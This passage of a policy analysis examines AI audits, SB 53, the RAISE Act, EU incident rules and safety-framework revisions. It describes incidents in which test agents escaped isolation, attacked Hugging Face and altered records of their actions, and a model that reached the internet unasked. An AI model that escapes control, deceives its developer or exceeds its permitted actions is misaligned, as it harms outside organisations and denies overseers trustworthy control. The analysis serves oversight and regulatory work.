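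Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, so that developers cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and developers. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises the accounting firms that audit American listed companies. On payment they recommend only that somebody urgently explore the alternatives, which seems timid given the results from Gujarat. (Several of the plan's 48 authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and could gain work from it.)

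The auditor's access has to change much more. In New York the auditor needs little more than a table of applicants and results. An auditor of a frontier developer might need to see inside the model, learn how the company trained it, read records of its safety decisions and interview staff.

The New York rules specify the calculation exactly but not what counts as a good result, and frontier audits don't even have an agreed calculation. Auditors would compare a frontier developer's conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice, so a company with weak policies would easily pass the first comparison. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose their own tests and criteria.

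Developers also cannot publish a frontier audit in full, because a list of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. The plan would let a company publish a summary and give the full report to its board, its executives and, "in some cases", regulators. That last condition is too loose. New York's experience suggests that companies bury bad results when they can, and requiring them to always give the regulator the full report would make that much harder.

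A bias audit in New York is valid for a year, but a frontier developer may change a model within weeks. Under the plan, auditors would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse if any of them stopped being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review.

### What outsiders could examine after the Hugging Face attack

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows how much access a developer grants when no law forces it to. In July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a list of what outside investigators need after a serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, so readers can compare METR's requirements with what it got.

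| What METR said investigators need | What they got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents |
| Full transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300, with slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
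| To judge whether the developer's fixes would work | Out of scope |

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI said it withheld the prototype because its own researchers could not use it either.

The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. OpenAI had traced the behaviour behind the attack to May, so the window left out the weeks in which it formed. They also agreed not to examine:

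- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach went
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern

These questions are mostly about the company, and an auditor following Brundage and colleagues' plan would ask them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

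OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. One exception is information about how OpenAI trained and used the prototype.

OpenAI had planned on two days but invited the investigators back twice, and Wijk and colleagues write that they substantially revised the report after both return visits. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received almost 1,200, which OpenAI had found with a simple search for every agent that used the message board. Had they left after two days, their report would have been poorer and based on a sample that the company under investigation had chosen. New York's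 auditors face the same problem when a vendor supplies the data.

The investigators could not read that much material, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. At the same price per transcript, reviewing the 3 million trials behind a one-in-a-million claim would cost over $900 million, although most of those trials would be far shorter than the transcripts reviewed here.

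Even with these limits, the investigation was worthwhile because it corrected OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents had broken in, which no outsider could have done from public information. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. That is fair about the cooperation of OpenAI's staff, but it is a poor precedent on scope because the company decided which questions about itself the investigators could pursue.

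### Laws that require an auditor

California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required leading developers to have an outside auditor check their safety practices every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law without that requirement. He told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the July incident.

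It is harder to say whether an annual audit would have prevented the attack. A winter audit would have come before the behaviour appeared. But OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents could all write to the same software store, a weakness an experienced security auditor might have spotted at any time. An audit limited to testing the model's answers would probably have missed it.

In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). New York's experience suggests that, to be useful, the audits must cover models that a company uses only internally, and the state must see the bad reports as well as the good ones and have staff who can tell a thorough audit from a careless one. The bill's sponsor, Daniel Didech, evidently does not think state law is enough. In September he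 joined Wiener and the New York legislator Alex Bores in urging developers to agree on a common pace of development and have third parties verify that they keep to it.

Two other Californian measures deal with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. If the certifier missed a serious danger, the developer would be less exposed to damages than if nobody had checked.

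AB 1405, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Similar rules could have helped New York, where the Comptroller's list of possible violations included doubts about whether some auditors were independent. A register can help keep out bad auditors, but it does not require developers to hire good ones or let them ask about the months before an attack.

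## Transparency duties and published safety frameworks

A frontier developer's safety framework is its published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Auditors usually consult it to find out what the developer promised, so they can check whether it kept those promises. Companies used to publish frameworks voluntarily, but since January 2026 California has required the largest frontier developers to do so. Most AI transparency laws have other purposes, such as telling people whether a video is real.

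### Who the information is for

Many transparency duties serve people who use an AI product or see what it makes. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that AI made it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

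These notices protect people from deception, but they contain nothing about what a model can do. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent already knows they are talking to a machine. A notice might help an employee who gets a call from an AI agent asking for a password, but an agent that has escaped its developer's control is unlikely to disclose that it is an AI.

Other duties, including the EU's rules on model documentation and training summaries, serve business customers and copyright holders. A newspaper, for example, can use a training summary to look for its own articles. The Transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice provides a standard documentation form that covers the model's design, size, training compute and energy use. California's AB 2013 also requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data.

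A training summary could show that a developer used thousands of chemistry papers, but not whether the model learned to design a weapon from them. The EU documentation is slightly more useful for addressing catastrophic risk because it records training compute, which lets the AI Office check whether a company should have notified it of a model above the 10^25 threshold.

Companies may also have good reasons to break these laws. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a developer may prefer the penalty for not disclosing to the copyright or privacy claims that disclosure could bring. In California the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that publishes an alarming test result takes a similar legal risk, because anyone who later sues over a disaster can use the result as evidence.

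Duties to disclose dangerous capabilities and safeguards serve regulators, researchers and people who will never use the model, as well as its users. SB 53 is the main example already in force.

### What SB 53 requires

Under the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Seven of them concern the danger fairly directly:

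- the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one
- how it reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside experts
- its protection of unreleased model weights against theft
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

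The other three are industry standards, internal governance and updates to the framework.

This list covers the development stage better than most AI law does, but the statute sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could presumably write that it rarely uses outside experts and still comply. The law also penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a developer that makes precise promises takes a greater legal risk than one that makes vague ones.

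Every frontier developer must also publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company, which is mostly information a customer would want. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, explain how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework.

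The report would not have covered the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 requires a report only when a company makes a model available to third parties for purposes other than developing or testing it, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that way. For models that stay in-house, SB 53 relies mainly on the framework, the confidential summaries of internal-use risk and the duty to report critical safety incidents.

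Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years, which an investigator could request after an accident. Companies must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

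Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, that is about 18 hours of revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that failed to publish a report on its model would break the law without facing a fine under it. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, notes that SB 53 adds no new liability for harm caused by AI. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), describes the bill as a step back from direct rules on how developers operate, after the governor vetoed Wiener's earlier attempt.

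### Staff who report a danger

SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not depend on the company describing itself honestly. A frontier developer may not punish or contractually silence a "covered employee" for reporting a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

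Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This high standard could affect whether an employee risks their job to report a concern.

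The framework strengthens this protection. An engineer may struggle to argue that a badly isolated test could foreseeably kill more than 50 people, but can much more easily point out that the company broke its promise to isolate its tests.

The main weakness is that SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In July, someone maintaining OpenAI's internal software store might have noticed a problem without having any such responsibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of the law. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a journalist.

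### Europe and New York

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice also asks companies for a framework, along with a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. As Wiener's office notes, companies make the European disclosures privately to a government agency, while California's are less detailed but public. A private report can describe weaknesses that would help attackers if published, but only the AI Office's small staff can check it. Many more people can read a public report, though they learn less from it.

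The code requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), they must send the AI Office every update within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed. SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish a material change and requires a justification but no list of changes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's SB 53. The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, would also have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law relies on disclosure instead, requiring large developers to publish a framework and, like SB 53, to report confidentially on the risks of internal use.

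One improvement is that developers must register with the state starting in November 2026. The state will then at least know whose documents to look for, unlike New York City under its bias-audit law.

### Can a published plan make anyone safer?

Publishing a safety plan could make a company more careful if outsiders compare companies and reward the careful ones, if the company fears being caught breaking its word, or if a regulator learns of a problem in time to act. All three require someone outside the company to read the documents and be able to act on them.

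Comparing developers' disclosures works best when the risk falls on the reader or on people in the reader's care. A hospital that buys diagnostic software will care about the error rate because mistakes would harm its patients. A company that buys a coding model has much less reason to care whether the model could help a terrorist, and may even prefer one that refuses fewer requests.

The best comparative evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, from training data to whistleblower policies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Those changes are a less likely explanation for the drop in cooperation. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers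 contacted submitted a report on their own practices, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

A high score also does not mean that a company's models are safe, because companies earn points for disclosing things like their energy use. Most developers published tests of their models' risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. The index mostly describes companies before SB 53 took effect, and rankings and reputation do not seem to have produced much transparency without a legal duty.

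### Holding a company to its word

A promise can influence a company even if few people read it, as long as somebody notices when the company breaks it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for this model against behaviour such as deception and sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

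As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had found no sign of this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

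Nobody has proved the allegation, and the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Still, the Midas Project could make a specific accusation only because the framework was public, and SB 53 turned what would have been an embarrassment into a possible violation. The weak point is that OpenAI explained what its rule meant in its own report on the model. That reading will stand unless the Attorney General takes the company to court.

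*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can use their published documents as a record if a claim later proves false. It concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. The argument also assumes that developers' promises stay the same long enough to be tested.

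Zhu collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers and compared successive versions from the seven that had published more than one. For each change that affected a company's commitments, he checked whether the company's own account of the revision identified it. The table gives seven of the twelve revisions he traced in full.

| Revision | Commitments weakened or removed | Strengthened | Added | Changes the company's account did not clearly identify |
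|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened or removed it 75% of the time. If new commitments are counted too, slightly less than half of all changes weakened the frameworks. But adding a commitment about governance doesn't necessarily make up for losing one about when to stop.

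Some of the losses are important. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by whether a model could double the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The new version replaced the number and the dates with "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its levels. Anthropic openly explained why it was loosening commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did, but its account left out other changes, such as dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

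Companies also failed to clearly identify a larger share of weakened commitments (70%) than of strengthened ones (52%) in their accounts. On a more lenient test, which accepts an account that mentions only the general type of commitment, they missed 30% of all changes instead of 64%. Zhu does not claim that companies hid the changes deliberately.

His figures are less reliable than they look because he wrote the coding rules himself, Claude models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is also one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, the results changed by a few points but the pattern stayed the same.

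SB 53 does not seem to have made companies' accounts of their framework revisions clearer so far. These accounts failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions finished before the law took effect and 67% in the five finished afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to measure the law's effect, but its wording gives little reason to expect one. The law binds a company to its current framework, which the company may weaken as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

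Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to their safety frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little effort, and Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions. It would also help auditors, who might otherwise treat a weakened framework as the normal standard. Companies could still weaken their promises, but it would be much harder to do so quietly.

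### Whether anyone in government is checking

Disclosure can also help a regulator who acts on it, but SB 53 gives no agency the job of judging whether a framework is good enough. According to CalMatters' transcript of the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, doubted whether anyone was complying and said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If that were still true, the law would have nobody to regulate, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in February that it was confident it complied with SB 53.

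Anyone can check whether a company has posted a framework, so her doubts make more sense for the confidential duties and for whether companies follow their frameworks. She asked Jonathan Snow, of the state's Office of Emergency Services, whether the office had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. He said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident had not met the threshold for a report. His answer left open whether any company had sent its summaries of internal-use risk, which are required even without an incident.

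The Attorney General can ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework before the Hugging Face attack, including its procedures for models that get around oversight. His November lawsuit calls the company's safety promises deceptive, as the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The promises were public before the attack began, but the lawsuit came four months after it.

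Bauer-Kahan told Snow that OpenAI's voluntary account of the attack would probably be more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53. Snow said that the summer's incidents had come to light through voluntary disclosure and that his office had since briefed frontier developers on what the law requires them to report.

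## Incident reporting and what counts as an incident

California's officials learned of the summer's loss-of-control incidents because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta chose to announce them. An incident-reporting law requires companies to tell an authority when something goes wrong, so that officials can respond and other companies can avoid the same failure. The law's definition of an incident largely determines what officials hear about, and most definitions start with harm that somebody has already suffered.

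### Collecting reports of present harms

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI launched in 2020 and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs. Anyone can submit a news article or other report. Editors check it, group it with reports of the same event, and record what happened, who developed and deployed the system, and whom it allegedly harmed. The database accepts reports of near harm as well as actual harm. An early entry covers a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018.

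The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents automatically by scanning news from around the world. It separates AI incidents, which have led to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly do so. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory.

Both collections depend on incidents becoming public. Journalists can find a crashed car or a rejected job applicant, but they could not have found Anthropic's three intrusions, which the company discovered only by searching its old test logs. The collections therefore cover incidents during development least well.

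Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not depend on the press. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a "serious incident" to the authority of the country where it happened. The Act's definition covers four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

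The provider normally has at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause.

Suppose a recruiter at the supermarket chain notices that the CV-screening tool rejects almost every woman over 50. The vendor would have to report this once it had good reason to think the tool was responsible, and the authority could then warn other employers that use the tool. This is a sensible system for present harms, although it will bind few companies until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

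### What SB 53 makes a developer report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four kinds.

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.
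3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Oddly, a runaway model that breaks one person's arm is reportable, but one that does $900 million of damage to a company's systems generally is not. The theft of a model's weights is not reportable until somebody gets hurt, and by then the thief may have had them for a year. An earlier draft set an even higher threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

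The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Officials would not learn from these which safeguard failed, who noticed the problem, or how long it had lasted. Members of the public can also send reports, but the Office is required to review only those from developers.

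SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which FindLaw reproduces, defines the same term differently. There, a theft of weights counts if it damages property, even if the model is not a frontier model. The law may therefore protect an employee for reporting an event that the employer has no duty to report.

The way lawmakers thought about incidents in 2025 may partly explain this. According to GovTech, the expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned recommended channels for reporting the impact of AI after deployment. SB 53's findings also refer to monitoring "post-deployment impacts". The drafters did consider the development stage, since a report must cover internal use. But their definition of an incident depends mostly on injuries, and an accident in a test environment may injure nobody.

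### Why the attack "did not meet the threshold"

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. He did not go through the definition, but most of it is easy to apply. The attack killed and injured nobody, and no one has suggested that it caused close to $1 billion in damage.

The clause on deception is harder to judge, because it requires neither injury nor damage. Its exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had altered records of their actions. If the agents did this to mislead OpenAI, whether the clause applies depends on whether the deception demonstrated a materially higher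 risk of catastrophe.

Officials could reasonably answer no, since the target was a software company and the agents were mostly trying to get a better test score. They could also reasonably answer yes, because hundreds of agents had attacked a company unrelated to the test and their developer had not noticed. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published, so he did not have the best evidence for answering yes.

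The Office kept its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it makes the attack sound routine. According to the CalMatters transcript, Snow had said at the hearing that the summer's incidents differed from the threats his office usually deals with, because "there was no attacker" and no human had directed the intrusions.

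Snow's reading of the statute is defensible, and if it is right, the problem is the statute itself. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the same hearing that the definition left "gaping holes" in the information available to the state.

### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, in September 2024. Eight Californian members of Congress had written to him calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". In his veto message, quoted by KQED, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The objection has some merit, since one of the Claude models that broke into real organisations was not at the frontier. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations.

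Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, because there were several ways to trigger it. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), supports him up to a point. It defines a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

- a model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request
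- its weights escape, or someone steals them or gains unauthorised access
- technical or administrative controls fail critically
- someone uses the model without authority to cause or enable critical harm

The July attack closely fits the descriptions of autonomous behaviour and failed controls. OpenAI had asked its agents to solve hacking problems but not to attack another company, and the isolation of its test machines had failed. The models would also have had to exceed the bill's compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, which they probably did.

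The difficulty is the opening condition. A "critical harm" meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage in specified circumstances, or a comparably grave harm. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed an existing danger without increasing it. The state could have answered that agents loose on the internet with stolen credentials are more dangerous than agents in a test environment. The state's argument seems stronger, which makes Wiener's claim probable but not certain.

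Even a clear duty to report would have helped the state little in July, because SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General and OpenAI announced its role in the attack a day after finding the evidence. An earlier report would have been more useful. Mission Local, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. If OpenAI knew about that at the time and the event had met the opening condition, officials could have asked about containment two months before the attack.

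SB 1047 also had duties that began before training. Developers would have had to protect a model against misuse, write a detailed safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, and these duties would have applied to the unreleased prototype. The bill would also have prohibited using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except for training or "reasonable evaluation". So to enforce this ban against a developer that ran a hacking test with reduced safeguards, the state would have had to show that the test was unreasonable.

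New York's legislature copied much of SB 1047's definition into the RAISE Act it passed in 2025. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline but closely follows SB 53's definition, so New York would probably have reached the same answer as California, but sooner.

For frontier models, Article 55 of the EU AI Act uses the same definition of a serious incident as Article 73. A single death or serious harm to property qualifies, with no billion-dollar minimum, but some harm must have occurred. The voluntary code that OpenAI has signed adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights. It also calls for reports to include the chain of events, a root-cause analysis and data on related near misses, which is far more than SB 53 requires.

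| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version | EU Article 55 and code | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours |
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, except for some deception | Yes, except for some deception | Yes, but the code also covers serious security breaches | No, a higher risk of critical harm is enough |
| Theft of weights that hurts nobody | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable under the code | Reportable if it raises the risk |
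| Hugging Face incident | Not reportable, according to the state | Probably not reportable | Disputed, but OpenAI told the Commission | Probably reportable |

### Do small events predict large ones?

Reporting smaller events helps prevent catastrophes only if the two are connected. The best-known argument that they are comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he claimed that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found different ratios but the same pyramid shape, with many small events for each serious one.

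Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele say that Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can check his figures. Broader statistics also fit the conclusion badly. Between 2010 and 2019 the rate of recorded injuries in American private industry fell by a fifth, from 3.5 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers, while the rate of fatal injuries among all workers barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.5 per 100,000.

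The pyramid can fail because small and large accidents often have different causes. Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, 95 from slips and cuts and 5 from leaks of flammable vapour, and that one leak injury in 100 involves an explosion. The refinery can then expect an explosion every 20 years. If managers prevent 80% of the slips and cuts, total injuries fall from 100 to 24, but the expected rate of explosions does not change.

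In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers had overfilled a tower while restarting it, and flammable liquid overflowed through a vent system and formed a cloud that caught fire. The year before, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions well.

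But the US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had already had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and that BP had investigated only some of them. Counting releases from that system would have revealed a danger that the injury count did not show. So the critics are right that the pyramid is not a general law, but small events can still predict large ones when both result from the same failing safeguard.

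Even then, the prediction is rough. If losses follow a power law, the number of events above a given size falls by a fixed factor each time the size increases tenfold. Suppose a regulator has recorded 1,000 AI incidents that each cost more than $100,000. Since $1 billion is 10,000 times $100,000, the expected number of incidents above $1 billion is 1,000 × 10,000^(−*a*), where *a* measures how quickly large events become rarer.

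| Value of *a* | Expected incidents above $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 | 0.006 |

A fairly small change in *a* changes the forecast by a factor of about 250, and the power law itself is an assumption. Incident reports are therefore a poor basis for calculating the probability of a catastrophe, but they are much better for finding safeguards that need repair.

### Aviation's near misses

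In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them, while the aviation regulator pays for the system. NASA's analysts read each report, can phone the sender with questions, and remove identifying details before adding it to a public database. The regulator also agrees not to fine a pilot or suspend their licence over a violation that they report within ten days, provided it was unintentional, did not involve a crime or an accident, and they meet certain other conditions.

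The system has received more than two million reports. They cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of events people report, but one good report can reveal a previously unnoticed hazard.

Collecting reports doesn't mean anybody will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the regulator's data included 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come too close near the airport, 85 of them serious. The helicopter route stayed open until the collision. A state office that received reports about frontier models would need staff who could spot such a pattern and the power to act on it.

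### What an AI law should count

After the Texas City refinery explosion, the American oil industry adopted a standard that sorts warning signs by how close they are to a disaster. A similar scale for frontier AI developers could look like this.

| | Refinery | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious escape | A large release of flammable material | Agents break into another company's systems |
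| Minor escape | A small leak | A model reaches the internet from an isolated test but does no damage |
| Safeguard needed or failed | A pressure-relief valve opens | A monitor stops an escape attempt, or misses one |
| Poor maintenance | Overdue inspections | Security alerts that nobody has read |

A law based on this scale would require developers to promptly report any loss of control, theft of weights or failure of an important safeguard, whether or not anyone got hurt. Less serious events could go into a quarterly count. In each report, the developer would state which safeguard failed, how it found out and how long that took. In the Hugging Face incident, officials would have learned more from these details than from any estimate of the damage.

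The definition of an incident would still need care. KQED describes a test in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then also found a way to reach the wider internet. A sensible rule would count the unrequested internet access as an incident, but not the escape the researcher had asked for.

AI companies could swamp an incident-reporting office, as American banks and other firms have done with reports of suspicious financial activity. Those firms filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, partly because a firm can get into trouble for reporting too little but rarely for reporting too much. OpenAI's John Lindsay told the August hearing that its investigators were working through billions of agent actions. But Anthropic found only three intrusions in about 141,000 test logs,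 and California alleges that OpenAI admitted to a little over 80 losses of control. A competent office could read that many reports, as long as the law did not also require a separate one for every blocked attempt.

A report can become evidence against the company that sends it. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the July attack, and California sued it four months later. A company that kept quiet about a similar event would have had less to fear. Mandatory reporting reduces this disadvantage by making silence illegal too. The state could also follow aviation and reduce or waive its own penalties for accidental violations that a company reports promptly. Like the aviation scheme, this should leave victims' right to compensation intact. Such protection would be harder to justify for a large company than for a pilot who has made a mistake.

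A duty that starts on discovery also rewards companies that don't look, so a reporting duty needs a monitoring duty alongside it.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From January 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised summary every year, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Some secrecy is reasonable. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetches software, and publishing the details before a fix was available would have helped criminals. But a summary of very few incidents may reveal almost nothing, and if the Office keeps reports to itself, it can repeat United's mistake. It could instead warn other developers privately at once and publish the details after the flaw is fixed.

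### Proposals to amend SB 53

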